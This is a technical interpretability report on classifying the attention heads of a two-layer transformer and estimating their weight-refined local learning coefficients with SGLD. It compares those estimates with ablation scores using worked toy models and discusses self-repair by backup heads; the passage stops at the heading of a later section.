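| 1:4 | Multigram | Phrases from news articles; phrasal verbs ("prevent … from"); words after a quotation |
| 1:5 | Multigram (Dyck) | Brackets, quotation marks and Markdown symbols |
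| 1:6 | Induction | Repeated sequences, especially in code and with punctuation |
| 1:7 | Induction | Repeated sequences in ordinary language |

Head 1:5 gives the clearest result. Dyck patterns explain 98% of its tokens in context, while the next highest share for any Dyck head is 43.2%, for 1:3. Closing brackets, quotation marks and similar tokens are a small part of ordinary text, so the share in a random sample of positions would be far below 98%. This figure depends only on ablation and the next token, so the head's attention pattern is separate evidence that 1:5 is a Dyck head. It mainly attends to the opening item that the next token closes. Wang and colleagues also wrote a synthetic set of sentences with brackets, and mean-ablating 1:5 sharply raised the loss on the closing brackets.

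For the induction heads, the procedure provides evidence of copying, which the prefix-matching score can't measure. Wang and colleagues report that induction patterns explain 48.1% of the tokens in context for both 1:6 and 1:7. In these cases, the head attends to the earlier [B], and removing the head makes the model worse at predicting [B], so the head's output normally raises the probability of the token it attends to. The automatic tests don't explain most of the remaining tokens in context, so the evidence is less complete than for 1:5.

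### What the labels depend on

Several labels in this table, most clearly those of the previous-token heads, depend on attention scores as well as ablation. Induction patterns explain 85.8% of the tokens in context for the previous-token head 0:1 and 58.7% for 0:4. This is expected, because in the induction circuit the induction heads match on what the previous-token heads write. Ablation puts 0:1 and 0:4 in the same group as the induction heads 1:6 and 1:7, since all four help with the same predictions. Wang and colleagues had to use the previous-token and induction scores to divide the group in two.

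They also set head 0:5 aside because of its attention pattern. Its tokens in context suggest that it helps with several n-grams and perhaps with Dyck patterns, so classifying by ablation alone would probably have made it a twelfth multigram head. When we later compare these types with groups of complexity curves, any agreement on previous-token, current-token and induction heads will therefore be with a classification based on both ablation and attention.

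The multigram type has a different weakness, which is that Wang and colleagues assign it to every head left after they take out the other types. They justify this on the grounds that ablating these heads tends to harm multigram predictions. The procedure has no category for a head that fits none of the types. Three of the four tests are for some kind of multigram, so any remaining head for which one of these three has the largest share gets the label, however small that share is. A head with a role that nobody has tested for would also end up in this class. The multigram heads range from 1:5, which does one thing almost exclusively, to heads that help with many unrelated phrases.

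The rule for choosing the label also matters. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with a head whose tokens in context are 30% Dyck patterns, 10% skip n-grams, 20% n-grams and 40% unexplained. Under their rule, this is a Dyck head. Under a rule that required a majority, it would have no label. Counting skip n-grams and n-grams as one pattern would tie them with the Dyck patterns at 30%. Checking for skip n-grams before Dyck patterns could also change the label, because a broad enough list of skip n-grams would include the Dyck patterns.

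Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there could be another pattern in the unexplained cases, so they added the inspection by hand. They conclude that almost all tokens in context of every head have an explanation at the end of training, in some cases only after this inspection. Head 1:5 gets the same label under any of the rules because of its 98% share. The choice of rule matters most for 0:7, which has the Dyck label even though the automatic tests leave most of its tokens in context unexplained.

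## The refined learning coefficient of an attention head

The local learning coefficient (LLC) of an attention head depends on how the loss responds to small changes in the head's weights, whereas an ablation score depends on how the loss responds when the head is removed. The LLC is low if most small changes barely affect the loss, and high if only a narrow set of weights works. The LLC belongs to singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights produce the same predictions.

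### Volume and bits

Let $w^*$ be the trained weights and $L(w)$ the population loss, the average over the whole distribution of texts rather than over a sample. We assume for now that $w^*$ is a local minimum of $L$. Let $V(t)$ be the volume of the set of weights near $w^*$ whose loss is within $t$ of $L(w^*)$. If we halve $t$, this set shrinks. The LLC is the number of bits that the volume loses, in the limit of small $t$:

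$$\lambda(w^*)=-\lim_{t\to 0}\log_2\frac{V(t/2)}{V(t)}$$

Losing one bit means halving the volume, because one yes-or-no answer picks out half of a region. The table shows this calculation for three toy losses with their minimum at the origin.

| Loss | Weights with loss below $t$ | Volume $V(t)$ | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v^2$ | Interval from $-\sqrt t$ to $\sqrt t$ | $2\sqrt t$ | 1/2 |
| $u^2+v^2$ | Disc of radius $\sqrt t$ | $\pi t$ | 1 |
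| $u^2v^2$, with $u$ and $v$ between −1 and 1 | Cross along both axes | $4\sqrt t\,\left(1+\tfrac12\ln\tfrac1t\right)$ | 1/2 |

For $v^2$, halving $t$ multiplies the length of the interval by 0.71, a reduction of half a bit. With a steeper loss of $100v^2$, the interval is ten times shorter but shrinks by the same factor. A model with $d$ weights that each have their own quadratic loss has an LLC of $d/2$, so in this classical case the LLC depends only on the number of parameters.

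The loss $u^2v^2$ has two weights but the same LLC as $u^2$, which has one, because it is zero along both axes. Halving $t$ shrinks the volume by 0.36 bits when $t$ starts at 0.01 and by 0.44 bits when it starts at one millionth. This approach to the limit of 0.5 is slow because the volume contains a logarithm. In general, $V(t)$ behaves like $c\,t^{\lambda}(\ln\frac1t)^{m-1}$, where the whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, here 2.

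A general formula for the exponent appears in work by Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. One first changes coordinates until the excess loss is a product of even powers, $x_1^{2k_1}\cdots x_d^{2k_d}$. The change of coordinates multiplies the volume element by further powers, $x_1^{h_1}\cdots x_d^{h_d}$. Then

$$\lambda=\min_j\frac{h_j+1}{2k_j}$$

where, if several sets of coordinates are needed to cover the neighbourhood, we take the smallest value over all of them. The loss $u^2v^2$ already has this form, with $k=(1,1)$ and $h=(0,0)$, which gives 1/2. For $u^2+v^2$ we can substitute $u=r$ and $v=rs$. The loss becomes $r^2(1+s^2)$ and the area element gains a factor of $r$, so $\lambda=(1+1)/2=1$. Furman and Lau's own example is $w_1^2w_2^4$, whose LLC is only 1/4. Such a change of coordinates always exists, but finding it for a transformer is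 out of reach, so researchers have to estimate the LLC numerically.

A head in the two-layer model has 32,768 weights, so its LLC can't exceed half that number, 16,384. If we multiply $W_V$ by any invertible 32-by-32 matrix and $W_O$ by its inverse, the head computes the same thing. The queries and keys have the same kind of symmetry. Together, these symmetries give 2,048 directions in which the weights can change without affecting the head's output, which lowers the upper bound to 15,360 whatever the head has learned.

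### One head, or one kind of data

The LLC describes all the weights together. To get a value for one head, Wang and colleagues split the weights into $w=(u,v)$, where $v$ belongs to the head and $u$ is everything else. They fix $u$ at its trained value $u^*$ and measure volume only among the head's own weights. They also let the loss come from any data distribution $q'$:

$$V(t)=\mathrm{vol}\left\{v\text{ near }v^*:\ L_{q'}(u^*,v)-L_{q'}(u^*,v^*)<t\right\}$$

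The refined LLC is again the number of bits lost per halving of $t$. With the training distribution as $q'$, this is the weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) of the head. If all weights are free and $q'$ is another kind of text, such as source code, it is the data-refined LLC (drLLC). Researchers can also combine the two refinements. Wang and colleagues do this when they measure single heads on code, though they call the resulting values data-refined. A head that stores only phrases that are rare in code should have a lower value on code than on ordinary text, because changes to its weights hardly matter there.

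The wrLLCs of a model's components need not add up to the model's LLC. Suppose two components have one weight each, $u$ and $v$, and both weights are zero.

| Loss | LLC of both together | $u$ alone | $v$ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

With $u^2v^2$, fixing $u$ at zero makes the loss zero for every value of $v$, so the volume doesn't shrink and the refined value for $v$ is 0. The same holds for $u$ when $v$ is fixed at zero. With $(u+v)^2$, a change in one weight can cancel a change in the other, so together they need only half a bit per halving of the allowed loss. Each weight also needs half a bit when the other is fixed, so the sum of the two refined values counts the same constraint twice.

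In an induction circuit, the second-layer head relies on the previous-token head's output, so one head's wrLLC at any point in training depends on the state of the other. A rise in a head's wrLLC is therefore not always due to changes in its own weights.

### From the definition to an estimate

Nobody can measure a volume in 32,768 dimensions directly. Watanabe showed that the average loss of randomly sampled weights gives the same exponent, and Lau and colleagues adapted his estimator in 2023 so that it stays near one trained network. For a head, it is

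$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(u^*,v)\right]-\ell_n(u^*,v^*)\right)$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on $n$ texts and $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampling prefers low loss. The average runs over weights $v$ drawn with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta\,\ell_n(u^*,v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right)$$

This distribution is a local Gibbs posterior. It favours weights with a low loss, and the localisation strength $\gamma$ keeps them close to $v^*$.

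The reason that the average excess loss reveals the exponent is a short calculation. Leave out the localisation term and suppose that the volume with excess loss below $t$ grows like $t^{\lambda}$. The volume at excess loss close to $s$ is then proportional to $s^{\lambda-1}$, and the Gibbs posterior weights it by $e^{-n\beta s}$. The average excess loss is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty s\cdot s^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta s}\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda-1}e^{-n\beta s}\,ds}=\frac{\lambda}{n\beta}$$

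and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives $\lambda$.

To draw the samples, Wang and colleagues use stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent on small batches of text with random noise added at each step. They compute the update and keep only the part that concerns the head's weights:

$$v_{s+1}=v_s-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\left(n\beta\,\nabla_v\ell_B(u^*,v_s)+\gamma\,(v_s-v^*)\right)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\eta_s$$

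Here $\ell_B$ is the loss on the current batch, $\varepsilon$ is the step size, and $\eta_s$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The paper uses the following settings.

| Setting | Value | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Step size $\varepsilon$ | 0.001 | How far the weights move per step |
| $n\beta$ | 30 | How strongly a rise in loss counts against a set of weights |
| Localisation $\gamma$ | 200 | How strongly the weights are pulled back to $v^*$ |
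| Chains | 4 | Independent runs, each starting at $v^*$ |
| Draws | 200 per chain | Loss readings that enter the average |
| Burn-in | None | Early readings to discard |

With these numbers, each step moves a weight by −0.015 times its gradient and −0.1 times its distance from the trained value, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.032. If a weight is 0.05 above its trained value and has a gradient of 0.4, the gradient moves it by −0.006 and the localisation by −0.005, so in one step the noise is usually larger than both. Over many steps the noise averages out, and the two pulls determine which values the weight takes most often. The localisation also makes steep directions count for more than shallow ones, which is not the case in the definition.

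Furman and Lau advise discarding the early draws, because a chain that starts at $v^*$ has a low loss at first, which pulls the average down. With a localisation of 200, keeping them makes little difference. Even in a direction where the loss is flat, the localisation removes a tenth of the displacement at every step, so the average squared displacement comes within 1% of its long-run value after 22 steps. If every step counts as a draw, keeping the early draws lowers a 200-step average by only 2 or 3%.

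The step size is a bigger risk. In a direction where the loss is $a v^2$, one step multiplies the displacement by $1-0.0005\,(60a+200)$ before adding noise. If $a$ is above about 63, this factor is below −1, so the weight overshoots the minimum by more at each step and the chain diverges.

### One estimate in numbers

Suppose that the model's loss with its trained weights is 4.00, and that four chains for one head give these (invented) averages.

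| Chain | Average loss over 200 draws | Excess over 4.00 | Excess × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 0.62 | 18.6 |
| 2 | 4.70 | 0.70 | 21.0 |
| 3 | 4.66 | 0.66 | 19.8 |
| 4 | 4.74 | 0.74 | 22.2 |
| Average | 4.68 | 0.68 | 20.4 |

The estimated wrLLC is 20.4. Taken at face value, this means halving the tolerated loss would require 20.4 more bits of information about the head's weights, out of a possible 15,360. The chains differ by up to 3.6, so a gap of one or two between this head and another is weak evidence of a real difference. Repeating the estimate at many checkpoints shows how the head's wrLLC changes during training.

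The table also shows how far the sampler's loss rises above the trained model's. Since $n\beta$ is 30, each unit of the estimate stands for an average excess loss of 0.033. An estimate of 12 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 0.40 higher than the trained weights, which is as much as the model's loss fell during all of stage LM4. The estimate therefore reflects quite large increases in loss, although the definition concerns vanishingly small ones.

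### Objections to the estimator

**The weights may not be at a minimum.** The derivation assumes that no nearby weights have lower loss than $w^*$. Wang and colleagues say that there is no clear way to check this, and that it is unlikely to hold at checkpoints taken during training. When it fails, the estimate can be negative, although no true LLC can be. For example, suppose that the loss is $v^2$ but training has only reached $v^*=0.5$. With $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, the sampler drifts towards the minimum, and the average loss over its samples is 0.152, against 0.25 at $v^*$. The estimate is then $30\times(0.152-0.25)=-2.9$.

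The requirement that the weights be at a minimum of the loss is in one respect easier to meet for a single head than for the whole model, because only the head's own weights have to be at a minimum while the others are fixed. It is harder to meet for data-refined values. Training minimised the loss on a mixture of texts, so there is little reason to expect the weights to be at a minimum of the loss on code alone.

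Wang and colleagues reply that, despite such problems, estimated LLCs have been useful in a series of papers as a signal of how networks develop. This argument from experience doesn't establish how large the error is at any given checkpoint.

The temperature is far from the one in Watanabe's theorem. He proved that the estimator is unbiased for large $n$ if $\beta$ is proportional to $1/\ln n$, and the usual choice is $1/\ln n$. The two-layer model saw 5 million texts in training, so this choice gives an $n\beta$ of about 320,000. An $n\beta$ of 30 would correspond to only 150 texts. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, found that the theoretical setting didn't give stable estimates for their language models. They list the poorly understood effect of temperature among the serious problems of current practice.

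The toy loss $u^2v^2$ has a true learning coefficient of 0.5, but even a perfect sampler, confined to the square between −1 and 1 and without localisation, would return 0.31 at $n\beta=30$ and 0.43 at $n\beta=320{,}000$. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare only estimates for one model with the same settings throughout training, and hypothesise that the distortion is then similar across those estimates. Wang and colleagues need a stronger version of this hypothesis because they compare different heads, and the distortion can depend on the shape of the loss around each head.

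**The true value is unknown.** No one has computed the LLC of any transformer exactly, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that their values are accurate. They say they have reason to believe the order is right, meaning that if one head has a higher estimated wrLLC than another, its true wrLLC is also higher.

The paper groups heads by the shape of their curves, using the distances between curves, which depend on the size of the estimates as well as their order. The groups could still be meaningful if all the values were distorted, since a consistent distortion is itself a repeatable property of a head. But the heads in a group would then be alike in how they respond to this procedure, and it would be less clear that they have similar complexity in the sense of the definition.

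### Tests where the answer is known

The main test uses deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss landscape is still degenerate in the same sense as a neural network's. The smallest example has two layers with one weight each, $u$ and $v$, and a target output of zero, so its loss is proportional to $u^2v^2$. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks of any size.

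Furman and Lau generated many of these networks at random, with different depths and widths and up to 100 million parameters. They reduced the rank of about half of the weight matrices to make the test more realistic. The SGLD estimates followed Aoyagi's values closely across several orders of magnitude, even when sampling started from weights reached by ordinary training instead of from an exact minimum. This gives some reassurance about the first objection above. In one training run, the network learned solutions of increasing rank one after another, and the estimated LLC rose each time the loss dropped.

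The comparison is imperfect because Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the lowest LLC among all the best solutions, while the estimator measures the LLC at one randomly chosen solution. Furman and Lau expected the two values to be close but couldn't be sure.

Furman and Lau also ran two tests on small ReLU networks. For a network with two hidden layers of twenty units, SGLD agreed almost exactly with an established sampler that uses all the data at every step and corrects for numerical errors. In the second test, they multiplied the weights of one layer by a factor and divided those of the next layer by it, which leaves the network's function unchanged. The estimate stayed constant as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had to adjust the step size for each layer by hand to achieve this. The formula above for an attention head has no such adjustment,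 so two heads that compute the same function with differently scaled matrices may get different estimates.

*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) later removed the weakness in the comparison by constructing weights whose exact LLC is known. It tested five samplers on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. The results are less favourable to plain SGLD than those of Furman and Lau. SGLD reached an average error near zero only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its runs diverged. RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adapt the step size to each weight, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less.

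Hitchcock and Hoogland also tested whether the estimates preserve the order of the true values, by checking for every pair whether the larger estimate belonged to the larger true value. The two adaptive samplers got the order right more often than the others, over a wider range of step sizes. SGLD underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate solutions but was accurate at more typical ones. Since the most degenerate solutions have the lowest LLC, this bias exaggerates the gap between the two kinds and wouldn't reverse their order within one network. However, the estimates at the most degenerate solutions also varied more, and this random error can reverse the order.

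In the experiment most relevant to this report, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the wrLLC of individual attention heads in a four-layer attention-only transformer throughout its training on the Pile. The true values are unknown, but RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves and SGLD didn't. When the step size was too large, RMSProp-SGLD returned invalid numbers, whereas SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate estimates without an obvious warning. Wang and colleagues used SGLD for the heads of the two-layer model. Their model and settings differ, so this doesn't show that their curves are wrong, but an odd bump in a single curve could come from the sampler.

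There is not yet a theory that establishes when SGLD works. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing guarantees require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. The loss of a deep linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$, so the guarantees don't apply even with two layers. There are also few independent checks on the method. Furman and Hoogland co-authored the paper by Wang and colleagues, and Lau helped develop the estimator.

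### Description length and the compression test

The definition already measures complexity in bits, and a result by Urdshals and colleagues makes this more exact. They consider a sender transmitting $n$ data points to a receiver when both know the model's architecture. The sender first transmits weights, rounded to some precision, and then the data in a code based on the model's predictions. Coarser rounding shortens the description of the weights but lengthens that of the data. The best compromise is to let rounding raise the loss by about $1/n$ per data point, because the total increase over all $n$ points then stays bounded.

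The price of the weights depends on what share of the weight space is good enough. If that share is $V$, it takes about $\log(1/V)$ to point to it. With $V$ proportional to $t^{\lambda}$ and $t$ equal to $1/n$, this is $\lambda\log n$. Urdshals and colleagues prove that there is a code whose total excess length is

$$R_n=\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1)$$

With a million data points, $\log_2 n$ is about 20. A model with one weight and a loss of $v^2$ then takes 10 bits to describe, enough to specify the weight to within about one thousandth. Two such weights take 20 bits. A model with a loss of $u^2v^2$ also has two weights, but its leading term is 10 bits. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can match the true distribution exactly, which are both idealisations for text. The theorem also concerns a whole model. For one head, the corresponding interpretation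 is the information needed to specify its weights given the rest of the network.

The description length depends on the architecture. Furman and Lau illustrate this with a model that has a single weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and outputs $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a simple function, such as copying the input, and $f_2$ is a long random table. To represent $f_1$, the model needs $w=1$, where the LLC is 1/2. To represent $f_2$, it needs $w=0$, where the loss grows only like $w^{16}$ and the LLC is 1/16. The random table has the shorter description for this model because the table is built into the architecture. A low wrLLC for an attention head therefore means that its job takes little information to specify in this transformer. The job may still have no short description in words, although Furman and Lau suspect that the two kinds of simplicity are more closely linked in real neural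 networks.

If the LLC measures description length, models with a higher LLC should be harder to compress. Urdshals and colleagues tested this on training checkpoints from Pythia, a family of public language models, using models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded each weight to one of $n_q$ evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest $n_q$ at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5. Over long stretches of training, this critical $n_q$ rose linearly with the estimated LLC. Linear fits that left out some checkpoints had an $R^2$ of 0.98 or more.

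Other ways to compress the models gave weaker support. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in the training of the largest model. When they added random noise to the weights, the results depended on whether they scaled the noise to the size of each weight. In the experiment closest to our subject, they removed randomly chosen attention heads and retrained the models briefly, but they didn't compare the resulting curves with the LLC because the curves were too rugged.

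The linear fits are less conclusive than the $R^2$ suggests, for two reasons. First, both quantities mostly rise during training, so they would correlate even if the only link between them were the passage of time. The straightness of the line is evidence of something more, but the curves look similar when Urdshals and colleagues plot the critical $n_q$ against the training step. Second, the size of the effect doesn't match the theory. Their informal argument predicts that the number of bits per weight, $\log_2 n_q$, is about

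$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

for $d$ weights and a tolerated loss of $\epsilon$. Their LLC estimates are in the hundreds. With at least 14 million weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per weight, while any rounding scheme of this kind needs at least one bit. The formula also makes the logarithm of $n_q$ linear in the LLC, whereas the fits are linear in $n_q$ itself.

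Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that estimates in the hundreds are unrealistically low for networks with up to billions of weights. The temperature is probably part of the explanation. They used an $n\beta$ of 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the sampled weights have an average loss 3.3 above the trained model's. Such weights are well outside the neighbourhood in the definition, and outside the range of the compression test, which allows the loss to rise by only 0.5.

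## Why complexity and ablation effect can differ

An ablation score and an estimated weight-refined LLC (wrLLC) both come from a rise in the model's loss, but they can rank the heads differently even with perfect measurements. Toy losses with one or two weights are enough to show why.

### Changing activations and changing weights

Ablation changes a head's output directly to measure how much the model's predictions depend on the head's normal output. The wrLLC is estimated with a sampler that changes the head's weights, and it measures how precisely those weights have to be set to keep the loss low.

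Wang and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. They suggest that the LLC is itself a kind of ablation, one that measures the expected change in loss under a "typical" change to the weights, drawn from the local Gibbs posterior. This fits the estimator, which equals that expected change multiplied by $n\beta$.

The analogy is limited because mean ablation always removes the part of the head's output that varies from text to text, while the sampler makes many random changes, most of which don't remove any specific part of the output. Some shift the head's attention, and others make it add random content to the residual stream. The loss can therefore rise because the head performs its function less well or because its output now interferes with the rest of the model.

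*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related measure, susceptibility, on the same kind of two-layer model. Susceptibilities also rely on random weight changes, and they measure how a head's expected loss responds when the training data shift slightly towards some other text. For individual tokens, susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss increase after ablation. This is only indirect evidence about the wrLLC, because a susceptibility is closer to the wrLLC's rate of change than to its value.

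### A head with a constant output

The toy models below are invented, and their numbers come from direct calculation, not published experiments. In the simplest one, a head has a single weight $b$, which it adds to the model's output on every text. The table compares three possible losses.

| Head | Loss | Trained $b$ | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | wrLLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | $(b-2)^2$ | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1/2 |
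| Silent | $b^2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Saturated | $\max(0,\,2-b)^2$ | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For the needed head, zero ablation raises the loss from 0 to 4. Mean ablation leaves the loss at 0 because it replaces the head's output of 2 with the average output, which is also 2. The wrLLC is 1/2 because the loss is quadratic in one weight.

The silent head outputs nothing, so removing it doesn't change the predictions. Its wrLLC is still 1/2, because moving its weight away from zero would make the predictions worse. A high wrLLC therefore doesn't show that removing the head would make the predictions worse.

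The saturated head is the opposite case. Any output of at least 2 is good enough, and training happened to stop at 3. The model depends on the head, but small changes to $b$ make no difference, so the wrLLC is 0. Similarly, if an attention head's softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position, modest changes to the queries and keys barely affect the output. The query and key weights would then add little to the wrLLC, however much the model relied on the head.

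### Two heads that share a job

Suppose each text has a sign $x$, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and the model should output $x$. Two heads output $v_1x$ and $v_2x$, so the squared-error loss is $(v_1+v_2-1)^2$. We assume training has set both weights to 1/2. The average output of each head is zero, so zero and mean ablation give the same result.

Removing one head raises the loss by 1/4 and removing both raises it by 1, so adding the two separate ablation scores gives only half the effect of removing both. Adding the wrLLCs instead overestimates the pair's complexity for the loss $(u+v)^2$ in the previous section, where each head has a wrLLC of 1/2 and so does the pair.

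Training could also have divided the work unevenly. With $v_1=0.9$ and $v_2=0.1$, the loss is still zero and both wrLLCs are still 1/2, but the ablation scores are 0.81 and 0.01. An ablation score can therefore depend on how training happened to split a job between heads, even when the split doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Now suppose that the second head is a backup that does only what the first leaves undone. Its output is $v_2(1-v_1)x$, and the loss becomes

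$$\left(v_1+v_2(1-v_1)-1\right)^2=(1-v_1)^2(1-v_2)^2$$

With both weights at 1, the second head outputs nothing. If we remove the first head, the second takes over completely, so the loss stays at zero. Removing only the second head also leaves the loss at zero, but removing both raises it to 1.

The wrLLC does not detect this either. With $u=1-v_1$ and $v=1-v_2$, the loss is again $u^2v^2$, so each weight has a wrLLC of 0, but the two together have an LLC of 1/2. We would have to ablate both heads together, or vary both their weights together, to see that the model needs them.

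### Steep and shallow losses

In these examples, the wrLLC is the exact theoretical value. The estimates that researchers compute also depend on how steeply the loss rises, which makes them more like an ablation score.

Consider the loss $kv^2$, where $k$ is a positive number. As with $100v^2$ in the previous section, the steepness doesn't affect the LLC, which is 1/2 for every $k$. For the estimate, the local Gibbs posterior is a normal distribution with variance $1/(2n\beta k+\gamma)$. The average loss is $k$ times this variance, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives

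$$\hat\lambda=\frac{n\beta k}{2n\beta k+\gamma}$$

Without the localisation strength $\gamma$, this would be 1/2 for every $k$. The table uses Wang and colleagues' settings, $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$. To compare with ablation, we set $v=b-2$, which makes this the needed head with its loss multiplied by $k$.

| $k$ | Zero ablation | True LLC | Estimate, ideal sampler | Estimate, SGLD with step size 0.001 |
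|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 2.34 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.48 | Diverges |

When $k$ is small, the ideal estimate is about $0.15k$, so it is proportional to $k$, just as the ablation score is. When $k$ is large, the estimate levels off near the true value of 1/2. The estimate therefore partly tracks how much the weight matters.

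The last column gives the long-run average for a chain with exact gradients. Because SGLD moves in finite steps, it spreads out too far in steep directions, so the estimate exceeds the true value once $k$ is above about 12, well before the chain diverges at about 63. Wang and colleagues put the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss) for the whole model at about 5,000 over training, which corresponds to a $k$ of 2,500. The largest eigenvalue for a single head can't be higher, but it could be much lower, and a real loss isn't quadratic over long distances, so it is unclear how much this error affects the published curves.

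The dependence on $k$ can reverse the order of two heads. Suppose each weight in these heads has its own quadratic loss and a trained value of 2.

| | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,000 with $k=0.1$ | 100 with $k=10$ |
| True wrLLC | 500 | 50 |
| Estimated wrLLC, ideal sampler | 15 | 38 |
| Zero ablation | 400 | 4,000 |

The estimate ranks Q above P, as ablation does, although P has the higher true wrLLC. Wang and colleagues' estimates can rank heads correctly only if the heads within a model have similar enough mixes of steep and shallow directions.

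The estimated wrLLC can also differ between heads that compute the same thing. Suppose the needed head makes its output from two weights, $b=uv$, roughly as a real head uses both a value and an output matrix. The weights can be $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$, or 4 and 1/2. The output is 2 either way, so every ablation score is the same, and the true wrLLC is 1/2 for both. But near the solution the loss has a steepness of $u^2+v^2$, which is 4 for the equal weights and 16.25 for the unequal ones. An ideal sampler would therefore estimate the wrLLC at about 0.27 and 0.41, respectively.

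The estimate also depends on $\gamma$. Baker and colleagues used the same $n\beta$ and step size but a $\gamma$ of 300. This lowers the ideal estimate by 28% for $k=1$, from 0.115 to 0.083, but by less than 2% for $k=100$. Because changing $\gamma$ doesn't rescale all heads by the same factor, it can change the distances between their curves.

*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) also warns against treating the localisation setting as a purely numerical choice. When the localisation is too tight, the estimate mostly reflects the localisation and the local slope of the loss. The backup pair is an extreme example, with a true joint LLC of 1/2, but an ideal sampler using Wang and colleagues' settings would return less than 0.001. We would therefore probably miss the backup even if we varied the weights of both heads together.

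### When other components compensate for a removed head

Real transformers also compensate for missing heads, though rarely as neatly as in the backup example. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* described it for whole attention layers, and a well-known case with single heads is in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three heads help the model answer "Mary".

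*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three heads changes the gap between the scores of the right and wrong names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. In the toy model with two equal heads, this ratio is 2.

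Gong and colleagues also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant head on any measure based only on a head's activation, the derivative of the output, and the effect of removing that head alone. They therefore measure each head's ablation effect twice, with the three main heads present and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking puts a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation and 50% for chance.

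Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, the amount its own output adds to the score of the correct next token, with the change in that score when they replaced the output by resampling. If a head adds 0.5 but the score falls by only 0.2 without it, other components have repaired 0.3. In Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models, many heads in later layers were partly repaired. The amount of repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

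They identified two mechanisms. In the first, MLP neurons normally cancel part of a head's output and cancel less when the head is ablated. This can't happen in the two-layer model, which has no MLPs.

The second mechanism is layer normalisation, which the two-layer model does have. Before the unembedding, it divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the factor shrinks and the division amplifies everything that remains. For example, suppose the correct token has a score of 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head makes the factor 2% smaller. The new score is about $9.5\times1.02=9.69$, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough.

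The size of the effect also depends on the type of ablation. One test used the 2% of tokens where a head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. Ablating the head amplified the remaining scores on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to classify the heads of the two-layer model, so their scores may include some of this repair.

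Attention heads can also compensate for each other. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small and found that some later heads change how much they attend to the names when the three main heads are removed. In the two-layer model, only second-layer heads could compensate in this way, and only for first-layer heads. If we remove a second-layer head, only layer normalisation can change in response.

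Rushing and Nanda mention that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be self-repaired, though they describe this as anecdotal. If it also holds in the two-layer model, the ablation scores of 0:1, 0:4, 1:6 and 1:7 should be less distorted than those of the multigram heads. Their models all have MLPs, however, so the result may not carry over. A direct test would take little compute, since sixteen heads form only 120 pairs. Researchers could ablate every pair and check where the loss rises by more than the sum of the two separate scores.

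## Clusters of learning-coefficient curves compared with the head types

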